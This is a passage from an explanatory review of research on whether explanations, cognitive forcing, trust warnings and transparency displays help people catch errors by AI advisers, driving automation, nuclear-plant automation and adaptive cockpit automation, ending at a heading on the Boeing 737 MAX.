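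The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. To test this, they showed some participants a message saying that the combination was unusual and that they should take it into account. The message led people to correct the price more, and among those who saw it, the formula no longer made a significant difference.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call the problem information overload, but this may not be quite the right term, because the two-part formula is short and there was no strong sign that the number of parts affected how well people corrected the model's mistakes. A few numbers may be enough to draw people's attention away from the apartment and towards the model.

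Wright and colleagues' 2016 convoy experiment also suggests that adding a little information can lead people to accept more wrong suggestions. Its 60 participants each received six wrong route suggestions. On average, the group given no reasons for the suggestions accepted 3.3 of them, the group given reasons accepted 1.1, and the group that also saw the age of each report accepted 2.7. The age was one extra number, but participants had to interpret it while watching for threats and answering messages.

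Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, studied eye movements and responses to learn why people accepted wrong suggestions. They concluded that people who saw no reasons had probably become complacent, while those who saw the fullest display were more likely overwhelmed by the amount or type of information. If so, the same mistake can need opposite remedies, and a designer who counts only wrong acceptances cannot tell which one to use.

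People also differ in attention control, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants chose unmanned vehicles with no, medium or high transparency. Greater transparency made people with higher attention control more accurate, but did not benefit those with lower attention control. This supports the idea that processing a display is part of the difficulty, but the finding concerns overall accuracy, so it does not show whether people with good attention control catch more errors.

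Average results can hide these differences between operators. If a display helps half of a group and does nothing for the other half, the average benefit will be modest, though perhaps no individual gets a benefit of that size. Organisations could select or train operators for attention control, but simplifying the display might be cheaper and would also help people who are tired or busy.

### The system's account is not independent evidence

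Operators can use a rationale to catch an error only if they can compare it with something that does not share the error. In the maze experiment, they could compare it with the walls. In the convoy experiment, command sent regular messages, some of which showed that a suggested route change was wrong. An operator who knew that the agent wanted to avoid fog could look for a message about fog, while one who knew only that it wanted to change route had to work out which messages were relevant.

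*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares this experiment with a second one. Participants in the first received information only about their current route, while those in the second also received information about the suggested alternative. In the second experiment, seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals seemed to matter more. Reasons may be most useful when operators have some independent evidence but it is incomplete.

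A lack of independent evidence cannot fully explain missed errors, though. Students choosing unmanned vehicles had a map and a list of alerts they could use to find each mistake in the recommender's graphs. Apartment buyers could see the number of bedrooms. Both groups had the evidence on screen, but they had to realise which comparison to make and then make it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

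*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides ways to keep people from accepting wrong advice into two groups. The first helps people understand the system and its reliability, for example through explanations or confidence signals. The second gets them to consider the evidence themselves. A common method in the second group is *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

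*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, they had to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate and pick a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75 per cent of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else, although participants could see the right ingredient in the photograph.

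Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made others decide first and then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. These designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
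| Found the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When people were forced to think, the share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice more than tripled. But they still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Even a person who has already reached the right answer may give it up when the AI disagrees.

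However, the averages in the table imply that forcing made people less accurate when the advice was right. They found the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with forcing and about 72 per cent with immediate advice. The AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice, so this five-point loss nearly cancelled the 19-point gain on meals where the advice was wrong. Forcing would therefore be a clear improvement only if accepting a wrong suggestion did more harm than rejecting a right one.

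People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most. When the advice was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 per cent in this group. Among people who scored low on the trait, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Participants who trusted the AI more or liked using it more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

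In a separate experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices before they saw the model. Seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Perhaps they noticed the odd combination of rooms while making their own estimates. However, this experiment differed from the others in several ways, and it did not randomly assign people to estimate before or after seeing the model.

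Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The method also depends on people being able to form a useful opinion of their own in the time available. A driver, for example, cannot wait 30 seconds before reacting to a car that is leaving its lane.

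### Warnings about trust

Another idea is to warn operators when they seem to trust the system too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in the unmanned vehicle task. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate or increase the benefit of a more transparent display, which did improve accuracy, speed and trust.

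The apartment message worked better, probably because it appeared with the unusual apartment and described what was unusual about it. A general instruction to be careful leaves operators to search for the problem themselves, and checking takes as much effort as before. However, a specific warning can only be given if someone, or some other software, first recognises that the case is unusual.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares estimates of its own trustworthiness and of the user's trust during a conversation. If the user's trust is too high, the chatbot warns them to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A researcher sometimes secretly added flaws to the chatbot's answers and lowered its trustworthiness score, which participants could see on the screen.

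The estimate of users' trust did not change in 16 of the 25 cases in which the chatbot's trustworthiness had fallen. Both experts and non-experts showed this pattern. When the warning appeared on its own because trust was too high, the estimate stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases. People may have missed the flaws, considered them unimportant, or noticed them and decided to carry on.

These numbers are weak evidence about users in general. Besides the small sample, there was no control group without warnings, and the researcher chose when to intervene. Ding and colleagues calculated both scores using weights they had picked during pilot tests and had not validated. The trust estimate depended mostly on whether the user accepted the chatbot's answers, and only partly on what they said about it, so it was closer to a measure of reliance than of trust.

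The comparison between the two scores was also flawed. The chatbot's score started at 92.5 per cent, its underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, so all 15 users appeared to trust it too little before they had asked anything. The chatbot's score was designed to rise when a researcher corrected a flawed answer. This narrowed the gap between the user's trust and the chatbot's score in all six cases where trust had been too high, even though the user's trust sometimes rose too. Measured trust calibration can therefore improve without users getting better at spotting the system's mistakes.

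### Choosing what to see, and practice

Letting operators open the fuller display when they want it did not improve accuracy in the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues. In the first experiment, participants reported a higher workload when they had to choose. In the second, participants with the choice trusted the recommender more than they did with the simpler display. The option could still reduce clutter, and people who ask for information may be more likely to read it.

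Letting operators choose when to see explanations may still save time. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people either requested explanations as needed or had to step through all of them in order. Those who could choose decided faster and were about as accurate. However, relying on choice is a weak way to catch errors, because an operator who does not suspect a mistake has no particular reason to open the display that would reveal it.

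Practice on known failures might help operators learn which comparisons to make. The nearest evidence comes from the second 2025 experiment, where the fuller display had an advantage by the last block, but the clear gain was in accepting right advice. There was no significant evidence that the fuller display had become better for rejecting wrong advice, although students had learned after every mission whether the recommender had been right.

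This was general practice, so more focused training might still help. For example, a trainer could show operators routes on which the software had missed rain and have them find the missing symbol each time. The trainer would then need to test them on new routes, including some with other kinds of error, because operators who had learned only to look for missing rain might become worse at noticing other errors.

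### When a display helps people find errors

The experiments become easier to reconcile when set out by what participants could compare the display with.

| Task | What the display added | What could reveal an error | Effect on catching errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy | Reason for each suggestion | Messages from command | Better |
| Convoy | Reason and age of the report | Messages from command | No clear gain |
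| Large mazes | Path drawn on the maze | Walls | Better |
| Large mazes | Path written out in words | Walls | No clear change |
| Beer reviews | Highlighted words | The rest of the review | Worse |
| Apartment prices | The model's formula | Number of bedrooms and bathrooms | Worse |
| Unmanned vehicles | Graphs of the calculations | Map and alerts | No reliable change |

Evidence of the error was available in every row, so having the evidence available is not enough. The displays that worked led people to make a specific, quick comparison. With the drawn path, they could compare the route with the walls, and with the reason for a route change, they knew which messages to look for. By contrast, the highlighted words directed people to evidence for the AI's answer, and the formula drew their attention to the model when the problem was in the apartment.

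A display therefore seems most likely to help operators find errors if it makes a specific claim that they can check against evidence from another source with much less effort than redoing the task. They also need enough time and attention to check, and a reason to think checking is worthwhile. When errors are rare, a signal that flags doubtful cases may matter more than a fuller explanation of every case.

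For the unmanned vehicle, a good display might mark the stretches of a route where the software often misjudges the ground and show a recent photograph of each stretch beside the software's assessment. If the software reports "dry road" and the photograph shows brown water, the operator can see the conflict at a glance. A paragraph explaining why the planner chose the route would take longer to read and might only make the mistake sound reasonable. But marking these stretches works only for failures that somebody has anticipated.

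## Do drivers who know the limits of their car's automation take over in time?

Many do, but knowing the limits does not guarantee it. On a Swedish test track, 16 of 60 drivers hit an obstacle in their lane after training on what their car could not detect. Displays that show when the automation is nearing a limit have worked better, though mostly in simulators.

Errors are harder to catch in a car than in the tasks described so far. A car that steers and brakes itself acts without waiting for approval, so its actions take effect unless the driver intervenes. Failures are also rarer than in those experiments. A driver may go for weeks without seeing one, and then have only a few seconds to respond.

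Researchers usually measure how quickly drivers respond and how close they come to crashing. One common measure is *time to collision*, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from a stationary lorry, has a time to collision of two seconds.

### Supervising and standing by

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and step in when necessary, even without a warning. A Level 3 system lets the driver stop supervising while it is running, but the driver must take over when the car issues a *takeover request*. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* explains that the SAE standard requires a "fallback-ready" driver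 at Level 3, and that standards call for sufficient warning but don't specify how many seconds. Adaptive cruise control manages speed and distance but not steering, and the driver must supervise it just as at Level 2.

A Level 2 driver needs to know the system's limits to spot trouble that the car may not warn about. At Level 3, the car warns the driver about the limits it can detect, so this knowledge matters mainly for the faults it misses. Drivers may not notice which of these roles they have. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) quotes American government guidance that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to the average driver.

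Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when Level 2 automation was on than when they drove themselves, although their mental workload was not significantly different.

A driver's intervention can fail in three ways. Suppose a car's cruise control does not detect stationary vehicles, and traffic has stopped ahead.

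- *Not knowing the limit.* The driver believes that the car will stop for the queue.
- *Not recognising that the limit has been reached.* The driver knows about stationary vehicles, but has not noticed that these ones have stopped or that the car is not slowing down.
- *Not acting in time.* The driver realises that the car will not stop, but hesitates or brakes too late.

Telling drivers about the limit beforehand corrects only their ignorance of it. It may also make the other two failures less likely if drivers remember the warning and connect it with the queue.

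### Not knowing the limit

Even owners may not know what these systems can do. In a study published by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, only two of the early adopters of adaptive cruise control understood that the system in their car did not detect stopped vehicles. Yet when a critical event exceeded the system's limits, only one driver failed to respond to its alerts. An alert can make up for a driver's missing knowledge if the system detects the problem.

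Some drivers have also failed to intervene at all because they did not know the system's limits. *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006) cites a 1995 experiment by Nilsson in which drivers approaching a stopped queue did not intervene because they thought the cruise control could handle it. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 26 people, some of whom already used adaptive cruise control. Users' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed. The study found no such effect for their trust in the system, though it was small enough that it could have missed a modest one.

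Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out problems that would occur, and one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 kilometres of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato also reports the experiment in a dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*.

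Beggiato and Krems gave participants a visual side task while driving and used the time spent on it to measure awareness, since a driver who expects trouble should spend less time on such a task. Correctly informed drivers cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Drivers with the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. The correctly informed drivers' behaviour is close to what naming a specific weakness ought to achieve, because they became more careful where the weakness applied without first experiencing a failure. However, the task measured only attention, so the result doesn't show whether drivers braked in time.

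Drivers' knowledge of the limits also faded. Those who had read about problems that never occurred were less wary of them by the second drive. In a second study, 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a real car along the same route ten times in two months, and they too tended to forget the limits they had not encountered. Rare limits are therefore the hardest to teach, since most drivers will have had no recent reminder when one matters. Beggiato recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of these limits.

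Honest descriptions did not reduce trust in the system much. Trust rose steadily among correctly informed drivers. It also rose, from a lower starting point, among those who had read about too many problems. It fell with every drive, and did not recover, among drivers whose description left out the problems. Dzindolet and colleagues' camouflage experiments similarly showed that people are more forgiving of errors they can explain.

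Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, examined trust just after a fault. In their driving simulator, people played a game on a tablet while a highly automated car overtook other vehicles on a motorway. For some, the automation malfunctioned halfway through, and the car gave a signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. In the first study, which had 31 participants, average trust among these drivers fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale. It returned to 5.7 after the next stretch of faultless driving.

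In the second study, about half of the 47 participants learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They also experienced a malfunction during practice. When the malfunction occurred in the main drive, these drivers' trust barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.7, while the others' trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 before recovering.

That is weak evidence that preparation keeps trust steady, because only 11 or 12 people in each group experienced the malfunction, and Kraus and colleagues tested whether trust dipped within each group but did not compare the two groups' dips. It is also unclear whether steadier trust is useful here. The car brought itself to a safe stop, so drivers had little reason to think worse of it, and the study did not measure how well they took over.

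### Not recognising that the limit has been reached

Seppelt and Lee's own experiment tested whether a display could help drivers who already knew the limit. They told all 24 participants that the cruise control could use at most a third of the car's braking power. In the simulator's heavy traffic, the car ahead often braked harder than the cruise control could, so the gap began to close. Half the drivers had a small dashboard screen showing a yellow shape that changed with the distance and relative speed of the two cars. As the gap closed, the shape became a growing triangle. When the triangle crossed a set of dashed lines, the cruise control had reached its braking limit.

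Drivers with the display braked sooner and more often. They braked at a consistent distance, about 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, however severe the failure was, while drivers without it took longer to brake when failures were more severe. All five collisions involved drivers without the display, but this is weaker evidence than the braking times. If the display made no difference and each collision was equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group about one time in sixteen.

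The display also seems to have prompted some drivers to take over before they had to. Seppelt and Lee clustered all interventions by urgency. In one cluster, drivers braked or switched off the system before the vehicle ahead braked hardest. Eight of the ten such interventions in traffic came from drivers with the display. Across all clusters, however, the share of safe interventions did not differ significantly between drivers with and without the display.

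The display did not appear to distract drivers. Those who had it answered spoken questions faster than those without it, in 2.9 seconds rather than 4.1 during the rain drives.

In rain, the display did not help drivers intervene, though they mostly kept the cruise control off, which left few failures to compare. These failures happened when the radar lost track of the car ahead and the cruise control sped up. The shape on the display turned from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, and froze while the radar could not detect the car. Seppelt and Lee think the fading colour made the freezing harder to see. A more basic problem is that the shape depended on the same radar as the cruise control, so when the radar failed, the display could not show the gap closing.

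The drives had unusually many failures, up to 44 in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee suggest that this made all the drivers more alert, so the display might help more on real roads, where failures are rare. But drivers might also stop looking at a display that almost never shows anything important.

Other displays have shown how uncertain the automation is at each moment. In a 2013 experiment, Helldin and colleagues put a seven-bar scale in the instrument cluster. Drivers who saw it took over faster than those who did not, and were also able to spend longer on other tasks.

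Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a single symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also understood better that the automation could fail, yet rated their trust in it higher. Their performance on a side task suggested that they paid more attention to driving in critical situations. Kunze and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, displayed several levels of uncertainty in a driving simulator. They found that people adjusted their behaviour to the level shown and that the display helped them calibrate their trust.

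These results suggest that a live signal helps drivers decide when to look at the road. Drivers who spend longer on other tasks are not necessarily complacent if they look back at the road when the signal changes. At Level 2, though, drivers must watch the road at all times. The signal also has to change in time. If the sensors miss an obstacle, the car may show high certainty as it approaches, and drivers who have learned to rely on the display will be looking elsewhere. In the income experiment, which involved no driving, people followed the model's confident mistakes more often when they could see its confidence.

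### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tried to distinguish looking at a hazard from acting on it. In three experiments, 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed driving automation, supervised a car as it followed another vehicle around a test track at up to 70 kilometres per hour. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved around an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or a balloon model of a car. The driver then had about three seconds to respond, although the obstacle had been briefly visible from a bend 14 seconds before the car reached it.

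| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Information about limits | Short, general instructions | Two-page manual | Half-hour training with videos |
| Reminders | None | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half, also to hold the wheel |
| Did the car brake for the obstacle? | Yes | No | No |
| Result | 6 steered away | 5 crashed | 16 crashed |

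Without reminders, drivers became very inattentive. In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The reminders largely solved this problem, and nobody in the second experiment looked away for that long.

Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) in the second and third experiments crashed. Holding the wheel did not noticeably help. Of the 30 drivers who received reminders to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who received only reminders to watch the road. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel before they crashed.

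The training in the third experiment had covered this situation. It explained that the car did not detect objects on the road, and a risk scenario showed that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Even so, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One had thought at first that the car "might handle this". Three others who crashed said they had realised early on.

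Most of these drivers therefore seem to have known the limit in general without recognising that it applied to the object in front of them. Half an hour of smooth driving, in which the car kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, may have influenced them more than a lesson up to two weeks earlier. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't acted.

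Victor and colleagues stress that drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. That fits most cases, but in the third experiment, about 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with about 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Inattention may still have left some drivers too little time to react.

Every group that had to avoid the obstacle had been told the car's limits, so the experiments do not show that explaining limits is useless. The first experiment gave drivers the least information, but in it the car braked by itself. The crash rate was 31 per cent after the manual and 27 per cent after the training. With only 16 drivers in the manual group, its true rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 59 per cent.

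The setting may have inflated the number of crashes too. A backup safety driver sat in the car, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five participants who crashed in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. On a real road, drivers would have more reason to act, but months of trouble-free driving might also have made them complacent.

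Simulator evidence also points to a delay between seeing a hazard and acting on it. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first evasive manoeuvre later with the automation on than in manual driving, which left them a shorter time to collision. The study found no consistent difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and reports the one isolated difference as a possible false positive. Most drivers anticipated hazards when driving manually.

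Trust may contribute to this delay. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator study by Payre and colleagues with 69 participants. Participants who trusted the automation more took longer to regain manual control in an emergency. In another study the paper describes, trust did not predict how often drivers looked at places where a hazard might be hidden. So trust may affect how readily people act on what they see more than where they look, although Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found no effect of trust on reactions.

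### What happens on public roads

Interviews can show why people use automation in ways an experimenter would not allow. Nordhoff and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both of which need constant supervision. As Mukherjee and colleagues recount, participants reported that the car's check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system in unsafe conditions because they were inexperienced or unsure of its limits. Better information might help the second group but not the first, who already knew the rules.

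The names of automated driving systems can work like the idealised description that Beggiato and Krems gave some of their drivers. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" have misled people about what the technology can do. They also cite a 2025 study in which very specific explanations of a car's actions could reveal its errors and make people more anxious, without making them feel safer. Feeling less safe may have been the right response if the errors were real, although Mukherjee and colleagues treat it as a drawback of transparency. It matters more whether these people would have intervened at better moments.

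Records of when drivers disengage the automation cannot show on their own whether drivers who know its limits take over in time. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla user says that if the car jerks the steering wheel while your hands are on it, "you're just gonna automatically disengage". Another found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. The automation also disengages by itself if it detects that the driver is not paying attention. A log that counts all of these as interventions will overstate how often drivers judged that the car was about to make a mistake.

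Safety drivers, who supervise self-driving cars during tests, come closest to the informed operators that advocates of transparency have in mind. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews by Chu and colleagues (2023) with 26 safety drivers. The drivers steered or braked in anticipation of problems, took over early, and relied heavily on what colleagues had told them about the car's weaknesses. This supports the idea that people who know where a system fails step in sooner. But the drivers had learned much of what they knew through practice and informal advice, and interviews cannot show how many of the early takeovers were unnecessary. Skilled drivers can also hide defects, because the manufacturer or regulator may never learn of a problem that drivers routinely correct.

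Even test drivers may not stay quick to react as they gain experience. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite an analysis of self-driving tests in California that found longer reaction times after more distance travelled. The analysts attribute this to growing trust, but the correlation could have other explanations, such as easier roads or less urgent takeovers.

Crash investigations show how serious it can be when a driver fails to take over, but often leave the reason uncertain. In 2018, Walter Huang died in Mountain View, California, when his Tesla drifted into a damaged highway barrier with driver assistance switched on. Mukherjee and colleagues report that investigators blamed gaps in the system's design and Huang's over-reliance on it. Papadimitriou and colleagues list a fatal 2016 collision between a Tesla and a lorry in Florida among the accidents that researchers have linked to misplaced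 trust.

"Over-reliance" could describe a driver who did not know that the system might fail in that situation, one who did not notice it failing, or one who noticed and expected it to recover. Clearer information before the drive would mainly help the driver who did not know. A driver who did not notice would need a better display or attention monitoring, and one who waited for the car to recover would need practice in taking over or a car that does not depend on the driver stepping in at the last second. Victor and colleagues argue similarly, based on the crashes in their test-track study, that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and the system is only assisting.

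## What happens with trained crews in cockpits, control rooms and ships?

Trained crews know their work far better than the students in most transparency experiments, but they do not always gain more from seeing how automation works. In a nuclear plant simulator, licensed operators detected more problems when they could see what the plant's smaller automatic devices were doing. When software carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, operators trusted it more but detected fewer problems. In a study of US Army pilots, a more transparent display increased workload.

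### Can students stand in for crews?

Experience could make transparency more useful or less useful. A reactor operator who knows what the pressure should be at each stage of a start-up can check what the automation reports against that knowledge. But crews have several jobs to do at once, and after years with reliable equipment they may have learned that checking rarely finds anything.

Few experiments can show which effect is stronger. Only four of the 17 studies in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues tested people who had experience with the task. Two tested car drivers, one airline pilots, and one licensed nuclear operators.

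*Novices as models of expert operators* draws on several experiments with simulated nuclear control rooms, in which students and experts faced comparable cognitive demands. It concludes that students can help identify safety problems related to workload. This finding is useful for judging whether a display is too demanding, but it does not show that students and experts would catch the same errors.

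Crews may not follow the well-known pattern suggested by earlier research, in which more automation improves routine work but makes people worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed older experiments in nuclear simulators. Two controlled experiments with automated procedures did not fit the expected pattern, although one of them mostly tested engineers working alone.

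### Making small automatic devices visible

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices that act without asking the operator. Jamieson and Skraaning describe five kinds:

- *Controllers* regulate things like temperature and pressure.
- *Interlocks* block actions that would be dangerous in the current situation.
- *Limitations* keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- *Protections* do the same for values that are critical to safety.
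- *Programs* switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

A "limitation" here means a device, such as an interlock, rather than a weakness of the automation. Seeing these devices at work can still prevent confusion. If a pump does not start when an operator tries it, it may be broken or an interlock may be blocking it. An operator who cannot see the interlock may spend several minutes looking for a fault that does not exist.

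*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-plant simulator. In the first two, the more transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant components. Crews also had separate displays for controllers and programs, and received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. In the third, automation took over whole procedures, and crews could follow it on dedicated displays. The table gives the effects of greater transparency, as described by van de Merwe and colleagues.

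| | Devices made visible (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation made visible (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disturbances | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detection of abnormal conditions | Better | Worse |
| Achievement of goals, such as completing a start-up | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

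The awareness results suggest that it helps crews to know why equipment has failed. In the first experiment, crews received messages saying what had failed but not why, and their awareness did not improve. In the second, they received spoken messages with both, and it did improve. However, operators rated their own awareness in these two experiments, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness rather than the awareness itself.

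The first experiment may also be weaker evidence than the table implies. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) appears to describe the same two experiments, in which crews dealt with two types of automation malfunction. It reports that the display clearly affected how well crew and automation performed together only in the second experiment, though the first showed the researchers what to change in the design. The later analysis may be more favorable to the first experiment because it examined separate measures, such as response time.

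### Why did the benefit disappear when automation ran the procedures?

In the third experiment, in 2009, the automation brought the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power and did some basic monitoring. Operators stepped in when something failed.

*Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of talks from a Norwegian human factors forum, includes slides by Jamieson that seem to describe the displays. One display divided the start-up into the procedure's stages. Another showed planned activities, the current step and any alarms. If the automation ran into a problem, such as a fault in the seal steam, it paused and held the plant steady. The operator then solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

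Operators liked the design, and the displays increased their trust, but they became worse at detecting problems. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that the operators also checked system information less often.

One possible reason is that the displays drew operators' attention away from the plant. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2009 experiment as evidence that showing the workings of automation can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. Distraction seems more likely than overload, since operators did not report a higher workload with the displays.

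The content of the displays may matter more. They showed what the automation was doing, so they could look normal when the automation had failed to detect a component failure and continued to pursue its goal. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists this among the ways automated systems fail. In the first two experiments, operators saw the automatic activity beside the component it affected, which made the two easier to compare. The automation in the third experiment also paused when it detected a problem, and operators may have come to rely on those pauses.

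Operators were also unfamiliar with automation that controlled the whole plant, so more practice might have helped. The effect of transparency is hard to isolate because the experiment varied other things too, including the staffing of multiple reactors, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios.

There is less support for the explanation that operators lost track of what the plant was doing. If they had, their performance should have suffered when it happened. Jamieson and Skraaning searched for such episodes using performance data, video, interviews and expert judgement. They found 17 probable cases, but process experts who examined them did not find the expected drop in performance.

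Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that the benefits of showing what individual devices do may not extend to automation that acts more like an agent. Their experiments don't show whether the type of automation or the design of its displays made the difference. Researchers could test this by having crews supervise the same procedure automation with two different displays. One would show the software's progress, and the other would place each action beside the plant readings it should change.

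### Pilots with four tasks at once

Busy pilots may have little attention left for an explanation. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: keeping a moving circle on a target, responding to warning lights within five seconds, changing radio settings when they heard their callsign, and moving fuel between tanks.

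Automation could take over one of these tasks when workload became too high and give it back when workload became too low. The system estimated workload using a model that scored each of 192 combinations of task states, rather than by measuring the aviators' brain activity or heart rate. It then chose the task whose transfer would help most. Because the system had the scenario in advance, it could also project workload five seconds ahead.

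Each aviator completed four sessions, one for each combination of two displays and two ways of handing over a task. The transparent display showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions, and the opaque one showed much less. In a voluntary handoff, the system suggested automating a task and the aviator decided whether to accept. In a forced handoff, the system took over by itself.

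Vogl and colleagues had expected transparency to reduce workload and improve awareness and trust. The table shows the main results. The effect size, η², is roughly the share of variation in the measurements associated with that design choice.

| Design choice | Result | p | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent display | Higher workload | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| Transparent display | Poorer understanding of the situation and of what would happen next | 0.005 | 0.29 |
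| Transparent display | No clear effect on trust | 0.098 | – |
| Voluntary handoff | Better understanding across handoffs | < 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Voluntary handoff | Higher trust and better-calibrated reliance | 0.002 | 0.34 |

The effect of the display also depended on whether handoffs were voluntary or forced. Aviators did best overall with the opaque display and voluntary handoffs, and worst with the transparent display and forced handoffs. They also spent less time needlessly watching automated tasks when handoffs were voluntary.

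These results look very different from those of the students choosing unmanned vehicles, whose work felt easier with a fuller display. The students had one task, and the display did part of it by laying out the calculations they needed. The aviators' display gave them more to read by explaining why the automation was taking over a task, but this did not help them tune a radio or balance the fuel.

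Voluntary handoffs may have worked well partly because they are a form of transparency. A prompt such as "Shall I take over the fuel?" shows what the system would do at the moment the pilot needs to know. It also requires the pilot to decide, so it is harder to miss than a line on a status panel.

The study is less informative about overrides because it measured workload, awareness and trust, not how often aviators caught the automation's mistakes. An aviator who declines a suggested handoff rejects the system's output, but accepting one means giving up control rather than taking it back. The simulator was also much simpler than a real cockpit. The result for trust was unclear, and with only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

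Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with more information in selected phases of flight or on demand. This should keep workload down, but pilots may not ask for the information, just as students who could open a fuller display without penalty usually left it closed. Voluntary handoffs also have a drawback, because an incapacitated or overwhelmed pilot cannot consent to one. Vogl and colleagues acknowledge Casner and Schooler's argument that forced handoffs can be a vital safety net in such cases.

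### The Boeing 737 MAX and a function pilots had not heard of

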